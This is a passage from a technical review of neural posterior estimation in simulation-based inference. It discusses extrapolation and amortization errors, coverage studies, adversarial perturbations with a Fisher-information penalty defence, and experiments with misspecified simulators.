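The usual checks on simulated data would easily miss this clipping. The lowest possible loss in this problem is 1.07 nats, the entropy of the posterior, and clipping raises it by about 0.04%. With 10,000 held-out pairs, the average loss has a standard error of 0.007 nats, about 18 times the increase from clipping. Scoring a clipped and an unclipped network on the same pairs would remove most of that noise, but their outputs would differ on only about 47 of the 10,000 pairs. Clipping also lowers the coverage of 90% intervals by less than half a percentage point.

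Now the sensor returns x = 10. The exact posterior is N(5, 1/2), but the network returns N(2, 1/2), an error of 9 nats. Its mean is 4.2 posterior standard deviations too low. Its 90% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.16, as wide as at x = 0, while the correct interval runs from 3.84 to 6.16. A network that had learned the line x/2 and extended it to x = 10 would have almost the same training loss and return the exact posterior.

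The loss can't distinguish the two networks because only about one simulated reading in 650 billion is 10 or more away from zero. An error of a million nats on every such reading would add less than two millionths of a nat to the average loss. The architecture, the random starting weights and the optimizer therefore determine how the network extrapolates to x = 10.

### When the wrong answer is nearer the truth

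Suppose the reading of 10 came from a faulty sensor and θ was really 0.5. The nominal posterior has mean 5, which is 6.4 standard deviations from the true value. The clipped network's posterior has a mean only 2.1 standard deviations away, and a log density at 0.5 that is 18 nats higher. Its 90% interval still misses 0.5, but by much less.

This is luck. Anyone who thinks that sensors fail even once in a million readings should probably attribute a reading of 10 to a faulty sensor, but neither the assumed model nor the network's training included faulty sensors. If θ had really been 5, clipping would have made the estimate worse.

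A network could also return the prior when given an unfamiliar reading. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar tendency in networks with image and text inputs. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, outputs tended to approach a constant as the inputs grew less like the training data. This constant was often close to the constant output that minimizes average training loss. In NPE, that output is the prior, provided the chosen family contains it.

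Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced smaller internal signals, so that fixed bias terms dominated the output. One loss they used, the Gaussian log-likelihood, is also the NPE loss for a Gaussian family. Networks trained with it on images of digits and objects predicted a larger variance as the inputs became less familiar, unlike the clipped network, whose variance never changes. But the pattern failed on some inputs, such as adversarial ones, and Kang and colleagues don't claim to know exactly when it holds. Their inputs also had many dimensions, whereas a scientific simulator may supply only a few summary numbers.

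The table compares three networks at x = 10. The last one is exact up to |x| = 6 and returns the prior beyond that.

| Behaviour on extreme readings | Output at x = 10 | Average training error (nats) | KL from nominal posterior (nats) | Log density at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the straight line | N(5, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | −20.8 |
| Clips the mean at ±2 | N(2, 1/2) | 0.0004 | 9 | −2.8 |
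| Returns the prior | N(0, 1) | 0.0001 | 12.6 | −1.0 |

The networks have nearly the same training error, and the last two columns rank them in opposite orders. One benchmark in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) is a version of this model with many readings and with shifted outliers mixed into the data. The paper scores methods against both a reference posterior and the true parameter.

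### A global fit and a single observation

*The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in general terms. The user reduces a dataset to a few summary statistics, trains a network on simulated datasets, and evaluates it at the observed summaries. The network is trained to approximate the whole map from summaries to posteriors, without using the observed summaries. If the observed summaries lie in the tail of what the simulator produces, most of the training data are unlike them, and the resulting posterior can suffer from extrapolation bias.

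Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, contrast the usual NPE loss, an average over all simulated pairs, with a local loss at the observed summaries s_obs:

local loss = average of −log q(θ | s_obs) over θ drawn from the posterior at s_obs

Training minimizes the average loss, while a user with one dataset needs a low local loss. The amortization gap is the local loss minus the lowest value that the chosen family can reach at s_obs. For the clipped network at x = 10, the local loss is 10.07 nats and the lowest value is 1.07, so the gap is 9. (Cremer and colleagues measured the corresponding gap with the KL divergence in the other direction.)

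Kelly and colleagues divide the gap into estimation error, which depends on how the training data are spread around the observation, and extrapolation error, which arises when the observation lies outside what the simulator can produce. They prove an upper bound on the gap that grows with the average distance between the simulated summaries and the observed ones, but the bound covers only the estimation error and is uninformative far outside the simulated range.

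Estimation error can be large even for an observation well inside the simulated range, because a broad prior can fill the training set with useless simulations. In one detailed model of a cortical neuron, 99.98% of draws from the prior predictive distribution had undefined features. In a study of pulsar timing, the simulated residuals spanned nearly 14 orders of magnitude. A network that must fit such extremes has less capacity left for the region around the real data.

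### The compatibility condition

The theorems of Frazier and colleagues depend on a condition called model compatibility. At some parameter value θ₀, the simulator's expected summaries must equal the value that the real summaries approach as the dataset grows. For parameters near θ₀, the simulator must also readily produce summaries in the region where the real ones fall.

The simulator can be wrong in some respects and still be compatible with the data, depending on which summaries are used. In the earlier weighing example, readings from a faulty scale pulled the average up to about 0.95. If the only summary is the mean, the model is compatible with these data, because θ = 0.95 reproduces that mean. Adding the sample variance as a summary makes them incompatible, because the model fixes the variance of the readings at 1, while the contaminated readings have a variance of about 2.8.

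Frazier and colleagues add some conditions on the prior, the smoothness of the posterior and the behaviour of the summaries. They also assume that the network's expected KL error at the limiting value of the real summaries is at most γ_N², where γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of simulations N grows. They then prove two main results:

- The network's posterior concentrates on parameter values whose expected summaries match the real ones. The remaining distance is of order ε_n + γ_N, where ε_n shrinks as the number of observations n grows.
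- If the exact posterior given the summaries approaches a normal distribution, the network's posterior approaches the same one, provided γ_N shrinks faster than the width of the exact posterior.

A corollary gives a formula for estimating how many simulations this takes. For 5 parameters, 10 summaries, 1,000 observations and a fairly smooth posterior, the formula gives about 178,000 simulated datasets, leaving out a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. It assumes the network learns as fast as the best possible density estimator, and Frazier and colleagues know of no theorem that establishes this for neural networks.

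The weak point for a practitioner is the assumption about γ_N, which requires accuracy at the summaries of the real data. A low average loss does not guarantee this. The theorems establish what follows from local accuracy but not how to obtain it, and Frazier and colleagues concede that the assumption can be cumbersome to check. They also argue that it cannot be met without compatibility.

With a realistic number of simulations, a network can be inaccurate on an observation even when that observation is compatible with the model. A reading of 10 is compatible with the sensor model, since θ = 10 would produce readings around 10, but the prior makes such values so rare that no feasible training set would contain them. A flexible enough network with unlimited simulations would eventually learn the correct posterior for x = 10.

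More simulations don't help when no parameter value produces data close to the observed data. Frazier and colleagues show this with a time-series model whose expected variance is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², which is never less than 1. They set the observed variance by hand and measured the KL divergence between the network's posterior and the exact one. At a variance of 0.99, larger training sets reduced the divergence, because a finite series often has a sample variance slightly below 1 and so the training data included similar cases. At 0.01, larger training sets did not reduce it.

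Frazier and colleagues conclude that without compatibility, it appears infeasible to guarantee accuracy, even as the numbers of observations and simulations both grow. *Posterior SBC* (2025) lists the lack of guarantees when real and simulated data differ as one of the two most pressing issues with amortized posterior estimators. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which concerns how much one dataset should borrow from another, draws the practical conclusion that the range of situations a simulator covers is part of the inference method.

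### Approximate Bayesian computation and exact sampling

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is an older way to do inference with a simulator. In its simplest form, it draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps θ only if the simulated summaries fall within a tolerance of the observed ones. The kept values are a sample from an approximate posterior, and the approximation improves as the tolerance shrinks. ABC discards simulations far from the observation, so they can't distort the answer.

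ABC wastes most of its simulations and has to start again with each new dataset. Frazier and colleagues compare rates at which the number of simulations needed grows. For ABC, it grows roughly as n^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters. For NPE with a sufficiently smooth posterior, it grows roughly as n^(3/2), regardless of the number of parameters. NPE therefore has the advantage in models with more than three parameters, as long as the simulator can match the observation.

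When the simulator rarely produces anything like the observation, Frazier and colleagues expect ABC to be more accurate than NPE. That depends on running enough simulations to use a small tolerance. At x = 10 in the sensor model, a tolerance of 0.5 would accept about one simulation in 100 billion. Keeping the nearest 100 of a million simulations instead would give readings averaging 5.6 and a mean for θ of about 2.8, which is not much better than the clipped network's 2. But the ABC user could see the problem, because the kept readings would almost certainly all be more than 2 units away from the observation. The network provides no comparable list of distances to check.

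Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses no training data, so it doesn't have to extrapolate when an observation is unusual. For a reading of 10, a sampler that converges draws from N(5, 1/2). If the sensor is stuck and keeps giving readings around 10, the posterior narrows around θ = 10, the pseudo-true parameter. That answer is wrong, but a user can understand how it follows from the model.

When the model is misspecified, ABC similarly concentrates on the parameter value whose expected summaries are closest to the observed ones, as the 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues explains. This pseudo-true value depends on the chosen summaries and distance, so it can differ from the one that exact sampling approaches. ABC also does not generally keep its stated coverage under misspecification, and common regression adjustments can shift the posterior away from the pseudo-true value.

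*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) describes the MCMC limit as wrong but interpretable. It notes that the simplest forms of ABC have a similar theoretical result and that neural methods do not yet have one. A network can still do well without such a result. In one badly misspecified time-series example in the 2025 review, NPE did well, while a related method that learns the likelihood gave estimates at the edge of the parameter range. Kelly and colleagues say that it is hard to predict how either will behave.

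### Where a summary network puts unfamiliar data

Many applications put a summary network in front of the inference network, and either network can cause the error. Suppose that in the sensor example the summary network passes the reading on unchanged and the inference network clips the mean. The summary is then 10, while nearly all training summaries lie between −4 and 4, so the inference network has to extrapolate.

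Alternatively, suppose the summary network saturates and turns every reading above 4 into a 4. The inference network then receives a familiar input and correctly returns the posterior for a reading of 4, N(2, 1/2). The final output is the same in both arrangements, but a user who inspected the summaries would notice a problem only in the first, where the summary is 10. Schmitt and colleagues base their account of misspecification on that visible case, in which unfamiliar data produce outlying summaries and then potentially incorrect posteriors.

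An ordinary summary can also lead to exactly the nominal posterior. If the summary network in the weighing example computes only the mean, it reduces the contaminated readings to 0.95, an ordinary value under the prior. A well-trained inference network then returns the nominal posterior without extrapolating. This is the right answer under the assumed model, but it is still far from the true weight.

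If the summary network also outputs the sample variance, the contamination becomes obvious, but the inference network gains another source of error. In simulated datasets of 100 readings, the variance is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a value of 2.8 is about 13 standard deviations too high. The exact posterior ignores the variance, but the inference network has learned to ignore it only for values near 1. Suppose its estimate of the mean rises by 0.05 for each unit of extra variance. This raises the average training loss by about 0.0025 nats. On the contaminated data, it shifts the estimate by 0.09, nearly a full posterior standard deviation, and the shift could be towards the true weight or away from it. If the estimate depended steeply on the variance only above 2, the error could be much larger and would not show up in the training loss.

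*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tested a misspecified model of radio propagation and refined the posterior with a form of ABC that uses MCMC. The refinement markedly improved predictions of the observed signals. The paper takes the improvement as a sign that summary networks generalize better to unseen observations than inference networks do. This evidence comes from one benchmark scored by predictive fit, and a wrong model can predict the signal well with the wrong parameters.

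## Errors when the simulator is right

Even when the simulator describes the real process correctly, so that the compatibility condition holds, a network trained on a limited number of simulations can estimate the posterior poorly.

### Too few simulations

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how often the resulting posteriors are overconfident. They ran seven inference methods on seven problems, including a queue, a predator-prey model, an epidemic on a grid and the gravitational waves from two colliding black holes. Two of the methods, NPE and neural ratio estimation, are amortized. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones and derives the posterior from the classifier's output. The other five methods start afresh for each observation. Three are sequential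 neural methods, which use the posterior from one round to choose the simulations for the next, and two are forms of ABC. The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072, and the posteriors covered at most three parameters.

Hermans and colleagues measured coverage on simulated data, using the smallest region that holds the stated share of the estimated posterior. For the amortized methods, they trained five networks at each budget and scored them on at least 5,000 new simulations. For the non-amortized methods, they had to repeat the whole inference on 300 observations per budget, which took about 2,800 CPU days per method, compared with about 200 for the amortized methods.

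Every method gave overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with small simulation budgets but could still occur with large ones. The two amortized methods tended to give more conservative posteriors than the other five. Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods can reinforce their own errors, because if an early round wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds don't simulate there and so can't produce the evidence that would restore them. ABC was sometimes overconfident even when the data were not compressed into summaries.

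Frazier and colleagues found the opposite error in a model of steel production. The quantity of interest is the rate λ of inclusions, microscopic particles that weaken the metal. The researchers trained NPE with different numbers of simulations and checked its intervals for λ on 100 replicated datasets.

| Observations per dataset | Simulations | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
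| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | about 460 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 25 million | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With 100 observations and 100 simulations, all three intervals contained the true rate in all 100 runs. The probability of this for a correct 80% interval is about two in ten billion, so these intervals were much too wide. With 10,000 simulations, coverage matched the stated levels within the precision that 100 runs allow.

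The training set in the fifth row is 50 times as large as in the first, yet the 80% interval still covers 93% of the time. The exact posterior narrows as the number of observations grows, so the network needs more simulations to keep the same relative accuracy. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* proves, for two classes of models, that the number of simulations needed for a given average accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of observations. Enough training can also make the error negligible in practice. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) reports that amortized inference recovered the parameters of cognitive models as accurately and precisely as MCMC.

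### Why one study finds overconfidence and the other excess caution

The two results are compatible. Hermans and colleagues claim only that each method fails in some cases, and Frazier and colleagues report results for one method on one problem. There are also two more specific reasons to expect the results to differ.

One difference is how each study measures coverage. Hermans and colleagues drew a new parameter from the prior for every test, but the replicated steel datasets appear to share a single true rate, λ = 100. This choice strongly affects the measured coverage of a network that has learned very little. In the sensor model of the previous section, which has an N(0, 1) prior, a network that returns the prior whatever the reading always gives an 80% interval from −1.28 to 1.28. If the true θ is 0.5 in every test, the interval always covers it, and if θ is 2, it never does. Averaged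 over the prior, coverage is exactly 80%. So a network that had barely learned to use the data could produce the first row of the table, yet appear perfectly calibrated by the measure Hermans and colleagues used.

The other reason is that small training sets can cause underfitting or overfitting. An underfitted network returns something close to the prior, so its posterior is too wide. An overfitted one has matched the noise in its training pairs, so its errors are smaller on those pairs than on new data, and its intervals are too narrow. Suppose the posterior mean is a weighted sum of 20 normally distributed summaries and the posterior variance is constant. A network with 20 weights and one variance parameter, fitted to 100 simulations until the loss stops falling, underestimates the variance by about 20%, and errors in its weights raise its squared error on new data by about 25%. As a result,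 its 90% intervals cover the truth only 81% of the time. With 2,000 simulations, they would cover it 89.7% of the time.

Hermans and colleagues trained each amortized network for 100 passes over its data, whatever the simulation budget, and their networks were far more flexible than a model with 20 weights. Overfitting is therefore a plausible cause of the overconfidence they saw, though they did not test for it. Their results with ensembles are consistent with overfitting. They averaged the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations from different random starts. Where the five posteriors differ, the average is wider than its members, and its coverage was consistently higher than that of a typical single network, though still too low in some cases. Training each network on a random resample of the simulations helped less reliably, perhaps because each network then had fewer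 distinct simulations to train on.

### Is it better to be too cautious?

Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse than excess caution. Scientists often use a posterior to rule out parameter values. An interval that is too narrow can exclude the true value and misdirect later research, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude some false values. A symmetric measure of error misses this difference. In one of their illustrations, a classifier separates an overconfident and a cautious approximation from the exact posterior equally well, so both get the same score. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits the study, adds that exact posteriors are unattainable but that avoiding overconfidence as far as possible is a realistic goal.

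The argument for preferring posteriors that are too wide is sound for a single analysis in which wrongly excluding a parameter value would be a serious mistake. It is weaker where many results feed into each other, because posteriors that are always too wide slow learning from data. Coverage alone does not penalize excess width, so Hermans and colleagues recommend also reporting how much information the posterior gains over the prior.

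A user who wants a cautious posterior can change the training objective or correct the intervals after training. For ratio estimation, Hermans and colleagues point to two modified objectives, the focal and peripheral losses, which give less weight to pairs that the classifier already separates strongly. These allow some control over how cautious the posterior is, but they come with no guarantee and need tuning for each problem. Correcting the intervals is simpler. In the example with 20 weights, the network's 96% intervals cover the truth 90% of the time, so the user could report them as 90% intervals. For an amortized network, this takes only a set of fresh simulations. However, the correction is an average over the prior predictive distribution, so the intervals can still be too narrow for some observations and too wide for others. A penalty proposed in 2023 as a defence against misleading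 perturbations also makes posteriors more cautious, but it is easier to explain after the attack it defends against.

### Observations that are rare under the prior

An average over simulated data also gives little weight to rare observations, even when the simulator can produce them. Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, measured the loss of accuracy directly.

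The network takes a time t between 0 and 1, a position and the observation, and outputs a velocity. To draw a posterior sample, a program starts at a random Gaussian point and follows the velocities from time 0 to time 1. Training is a least-squares regression. Each step draws a Gaussian point X₀, a parameter X₁ with data simulated from it, and a time t, then adjusts the network to predict X₁ − X₀ from the data, the time and the intermediate point (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁.

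To measure accuracy, Blechschmidt and colleagues used the network's samples as proposals in an MCMC algorithm. The chain moves from θ to a proposed θ′ with probability

min(1, w(θ′)/w(θ)), where w = posterior density / network density

If the network were exact, w would be constant and the chain would accept every proposal. In general, the average acceptance rate A limits how far the network's output can be from the exact posterior:

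(1 − A)/2 ≤ total variation distance ≤ 1 − A

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The method needs a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, so it suits a study like this one better than it suits most NPE applications.

In a first test, the network was trained on a million simulations of a diffusion equation with two unknown constants. The acceptance rate fell from 99.48% for an observation that was likely under the prior to 96.41% for a less likely one and 84.22% for a highly unlikely one, with no sharp boundary beyond which the network failed.

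In the second, harder test, the unknown was the diffusion coefficient at each point of an interval, a function they described with 128 numbers. The data were 256 noisy measurements of the equation's solution, and the network trained on 2 million simulated pairs. They then tried four true functions: a sine curve, a piecewise constant function and two random draws from the prior. To see how unusual each observation was, they standardized each measurement by its mean and standard deviation over the training data and took the root mean square, which they call the radius. Its median over the training data was 0.85.

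| | Sine curve | Piecewise constant | First prior draw | Second prior draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the observation | 2.53 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Acceptance rate, basic network | 0.66% | 11.21% | 5.97% | 5.47% |
| Acceptance rate, improved network | 4.65% | 51.63% | 39.85% | 39.89% |

The sine observation lies at 2.96 times the median radius, and only 0.12% of the training data lie beyond it. Its acceptance rate is roughly a tenth of the others'. The improved network's total variation distance is 0.48 to 0.95 for the sine curve and 0.24 to 0.48 for the piecewise constant function.

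The low acceptance rates in the second row have another cause. Here the data determine some of the 128 numbers very precisely, narrowing one of them to about 1/180 of its prior range for three of the four functions. The training loss weights all 128 numbers equally, so an error of one hundredth on the prior's scale adds almost nothing to the loss, even if it exceeds the width of the posterior. The basic network made that number's posterior about twice as wide as it should have been. The posterior in the steel example was also too wide, and there too the network's error was large compared with a narrow posterior. Giving the precisely determined numbers more weight, building a Gaussian approximation into the network and enlarging the network raised the acceptance rate for the first prior draw from 6% to 40%.

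The sine curve did worst even though its posterior was the widest of the four, so narrow posteriors can't explain its result. The improvements added at most 4 percentage points for the sine curve, compared with 9 to 40 for the other three functions. That is what one would expect if the network had enough capacity but too little training data near this observation. With fewer measurements and more noise, which widen the posterior, the basic network's acceptance rate was 51% for the sine curve and at least 70% for the others. Being rare in the training data therefore hurt the sine curve much more when its posterior was also narrow.

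It did not matter whether the true function looked like a draw from the prior. The piecewise constant function does not, but its observation was the most central of the four and had the highest acceptance rate. Four observations is a small sample, but Blechschmidt and colleagues report the same effect in a second problem, reconstructing the inside of an object from electrical measurements on its surface. The radius is also a crude measure, because it treats the 256 measurements separately and would miss an observation whose values are individually ordinary but unusual in combination.

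These errors are hard to see. Even with the basic network, the posterior mean and the 95% band for the unknown function matched a long MCMC run to within 2%. An observation at least this unusual has a probability of 0.12%, so about 1,200 would occur among the million observations the carbon dioxide satellite processes each day, even if the simulator were perfect.

### Small perturbations chosen to mislead

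So far the observations have been ordinary output of the simulator, if sometimes rare. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, asked how much damage a small deliberate change to the data can do. For an observation x, they searched for the perturbation δ that changes the network's output most:

maximize KL(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

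The tested limits ε ranged from 0.1 to 2.0, in units of the average standard deviation of the simulated data. Each limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation, so the change at each point can be tiny. For a voltage trace with 200 time points, ε = 1 allows an average change of 0.07 standard deviations per point.

Researchers trained NPE on 100,000 simulations for each of six problems and attacked 10,000 new observations. As a baseline, they added random noise of the same size. The attack always changed the posterior more than the noise did, by several orders of magnitude in every problem except a linear Gaussian one. Under stronger attacks, the posteriors became overconfident around wrong parameter values.

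The exact posterior also changes with the data, so a large change in the network's posterior is not necessarily an error. Suppose θ ~ N(0, 1) and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a one-dimensional problem similar to their linear one. The exact posterior then has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Shifting the reading by 0.1 standard deviations of the simulated data moves the posterior by about one of its own standard deviations, and a shift ten times as large produces a KL divergence of about 50 nats between the original and shifted posteriors. Such shifts would also reduce coverage of the original parameter, even with perfect inference.

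Better evidence comes from data simulated with parameters drawn from the network's posterior. If the posterior were right, these data should resemble the perturbed observation, but they resembled neither it nor the original. In one example, a neuron's voltage trace had one spike, while the traces simulated from the network's posterior under attack had two. For some of the problems, Gloeckler and colleagues also used MCMC to compute the true posterior for the perturbed data and confirmed that the network's approximation was poor.

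Attacks on different networks for the same simulator differed greatly, which suggests that they mostly exploited peculiarities of each network. The perturbations may also have pushed some data outside what the simulator can produce. In an epidemic model, for example, the altered data showed infections rising again after they had almost died out. Measurement errors in a laboratory are not chosen to mislead, and random noise did far less harm, so these results describe a worst case rather than a typical one.

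### The Fisher-information penalty

For a small perturbation, the change in the network's output is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I(x) δ

where I(x) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over draws of θ from q, and g is the gradient of log q(θ | x) with respect to the data. Its largest eigenvalue shows how sensitive the network is in its most vulnerable direction. Gloeckler and colleagues penalize the trace of the matrix instead, because it is cheaper to compute and is never smaller than that eigenvalue. The new loss is

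average of [−log q(θ | x) + β × trace of I(x)]

with β setting the strength of the penalty.

The sensor model shows why this produces cautious posteriors. Let the network output N(ax, v), where the exact answer is a = 1/2 and v = 1/2. The trace is then a²/v, and minimizing the penalized loss gives

a = 1/(2(1 + β)) and v = 1 − a

As the penalty weight β grows, the output moves from the exact posterior towards the prior. For a reading of 2, the exact posterior is N(1, 0.5), while β = 1 gives N(0.5, 0.75). With β = 1, a small shift in the reading changes the output only a sixth as much as it changes the exact posterior, measured in KL divergence. The 90% intervals contain the true value 92.8% of the time, and average accuracy falls by 0.12 nats. A milder penalty of β = 0.1 reduces the sensitivity by about a quarter and lowers accuracy by only 0.006 nats. More simulations would not remove this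 bias, because the penalty changes the optimum.

In experiments, Gloeckler and colleagues obtained much more stable posteriors over a range of intermediate penalties, with a small loss of accuracy on unperturbed data. The penalty made coverage more conservative in all six problems, and the intervals often stayed too wide rather than too narrow even under fairly strong attacks. It also worked on a 31-parameter model of a neural circuit in a crab, with a network trained on 750,000 simulations. Under attack, the network trained without the penalty was overconfident and its simulated traces no longer matched the data, whereas with the penalty the traces matched and the posterior was underconfident. Ensembles and adding noise to the training data barely helped against these attacks, although ensembles had raised coverage in the study by Hermans and colleagues.

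Across the six problems, training with the penalty took about four times as long as standard NPE. Defences that generate attacks during training protected the networks about equally well but took up to ten times as long as the penalty. The wider posteriors affect every later user, including those whose data no one has tampered with. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* found a similar trade-off with a method that modifies the training data instead of the loss. The network lost more precision as it became more robust.

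## Experiments with misspecified simulators

Real data often could not have come from the simulator, because simulators leave out things like sensor failures and late reports from clinics. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate ways inference can then go wrong. The network may approximate the nominal posterior badly because the observation is unlike its training data. The nominal posterior may also be misleading, in which case even a perfect network would give a bad answer. Most experiments measure either the first error or the two combined. In some experiments, a short calculation gives the contribution of each.

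### A broad comparison on altered data

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) tested NPE, neural ratio estimation and neural likelihood estimation (NLE). NLE trains a network to approximate p(x | θ) and then draws posterior samples with MCMC. For each task, they simulated 50 observations and altered each one at four levels of severity, σ = 1 to 4. They chose tasks whose nominal posterior they could sample reliably, so they could measure the network's error separately from the model's.

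In the simplest task, the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 25, and the data are 100 readings around θ with variance 1. The network receives the mean and standard deviation of the readings. The observed data differ from the simulated data by having extra noise, with standard deviation σ, added to every reading. Across simulated datasets, the standard deviation of the readings is close to 1 and itself has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. At σ = 1 the observed value is near 1.41, about 6 standard deviations too high, and at σ = 2 it is near 2.24, about 17 too high. The exact posterior depends only on the mean of the readings and is centred almost exactly on it, with a standard deviation of 0.10 at every σ.

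Without added noise, all three methods matched this posterior closely. At σ = 2, all three were highly inaccurate, and the NPE and NLE posteriors did not overlap at all. When Cannon and colleagues retrained the networks from new random seeds, accuracy declined similarly as noise increased. But the error of any single network was unpredictable, so they concluded that a user could not correct for it by modelling the bias.

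Even exact inference can lose its stated coverage when the model is wrong, so Cannon and colleagues adapted the coverage measure for the full comparison. For each altered observation, they drew parameters from the nominal posterior and checked what fraction fell inside the network's 90% region. A perfect approximation scores 90%, however wrong the model is.

A low score can mean that the posterior is too narrow or that it is in the wrong place. A normal posterior scores 74% if it has the right width but is one standard deviation off centre, or if it is correctly centred but about a third too narrow. A posterior that the paper calls overconfident could therefore have either fault.

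The other two main tasks were harder. One is a stochastic-volatility model, which generates a financial time series whose spread drifts over 100 steps. To imitate a market shock, Cannon and colleagues multiplied 16 consecutive values by 5σ. The other is a benchmark called SLCP ("simple likelihood, complex posterior"), which draws four points in a plane from a normal distribution whose mean and covariance are determined by five parameters. For this task, they added noise to each point.

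| | Gaussian with two summaries | Stochastic volatility | SLCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulations | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Neural methods | Ratio estimation best at high σ | NLE unusable; none satisfactory at every level | Increasingly overconfident and variable |
| Rejection ABC | Conservative at every level | Not conservative | Slightly overconfident at the highest level only |

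In all three tasks, the neural posteriors deteriorated as σ grew. On the Gaussian and SLCP tasks, individual networks also differed more from one another. Larger training sets helped. With 1,000 simulations, Cannon and colleagues marked both NPE and NLE as unusable at three of the four altered levels of the Gaussian task. With 100,000, they marked neither as unusable, although coverage still declined as σ grew. Changing the size of the networks or the type of normalizing flow made no qualitative difference.

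NLE also failed on the time-series example in the 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues. The example is a moving-average model, in which each value combines a new random shock with part of the previous shock. NPE did well on it but badly on the Gaussian task, so its success on one misspecified problem is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

ABC kept the nearest 1% of 100,000 simulations, a loose tolerance that tends to give wide posteriors, and coverage does not penalize width. So although ABC was safer than the networks on two of the tasks, it was not necessarily more accurate.

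Cannon and colleagues describe their alterations as relatively innocuous, which is truer of some than of others. In the SLCP task, as they define it, the added noise has a standard deviation of at least 100 even at σ = 1, while the largest standard deviation the model allows is 9. Under Bayes' rule, such data push the two spread parameters to the limits of the prior. The nominal posterior is then a poor guide to the original parameters, and so is a network that matches it perfectly. The Gaussian task at σ = 1 is a more realistic test, since a laboratory could easily underestimate its noise variance by a factor of two.

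### Ensembles and flatter minima

One of the two remedies Cannon and colleagues tried was an ensemble, which averages several posteriors. Ensembles had raised coverage in the study by Hermans and colleagues, where the simulator was correct. With altered data, they helped in most settings but did not prevent failure. On the Gaussian task, the ensemble was sometimes less conservative than its members were on average. An average of posteriors can cover the right region only if at least one of them does, so if they all miss it in different directions, the average is wider but misses it too.

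The second remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, changes the optimizer to favor network weights in a flat part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Networks with such weights often generalize better. On the Gaussian task, it helped NPE substantially but somewhat worsened the other two methods at high σ. On SLCP, it helped the other two but not NPE. On the volatility task, it made a noticeable difference only to NLE, which remained unusable.

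This lack of a pattern is not surprising, since the optimizer measures flatness only on simulated data.

### Cases where the network is at fault

Ward and colleagues used the same Gaussian model and gave the real readings a variance of 2, which corresponds to σ = 1 above. They trained NPE on 50,000 simulations, tested it on 1,000 observations, and compared its estimates with the true parameter. The mean squared error of the posterior mean was 0.17 in units of the prior variance, which is a root-mean-square error of about 2.1 in the original units of θ. The mean of the nominal posterior would have had a root-mean-square error of 0.14.

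The nominal posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10, but the average of 100 such readings has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the posterior's 90% intervals contain the true value only about three quarters of the time. This problem is small compared with the network's average error, which is about 20 times the correct width of the posterior. A few extreme misses could account for much of that average, and Ward and colleagues report occasional catastrophic failures. In the example they plot, NPE placed most of its probability far from the posterior that the correct noise variance would give, and its posterior was much too narrow for the size of its error. When they raised the variance of the readings to 4, NPE put almost no probability within four standard deviations of the correct posterior mean.

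A bad prior can cause the same kind of failure even when the simulator is correct. Schmitt and colleagues trained NPE to estimate two means from 100 readings of variance 1, with an N(0, 1) prior for each mean. They then tested it on data whose means came from a prior with a different centre or spread. With 100 readings, the prior hardly affects the exact posterior. If a true mean is 5, the exact posterior under the training prior is centred near 4.95, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so MCMC would give a good estimate. But the more the test prior differed from the training prior, the further NPE's posterior means generally were from the exact ones. Schmitt and colleagues report only the size of these differences, not their direction or the width of NPE's posterior.

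Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, found a similar failure in the Ricker model, which describes an animal population N from one time step to the next:

N_{t+1} = N_t exp(θ₁ − N_t + e_t), with counts x_t ~ Poisson(θ₂ N_t)

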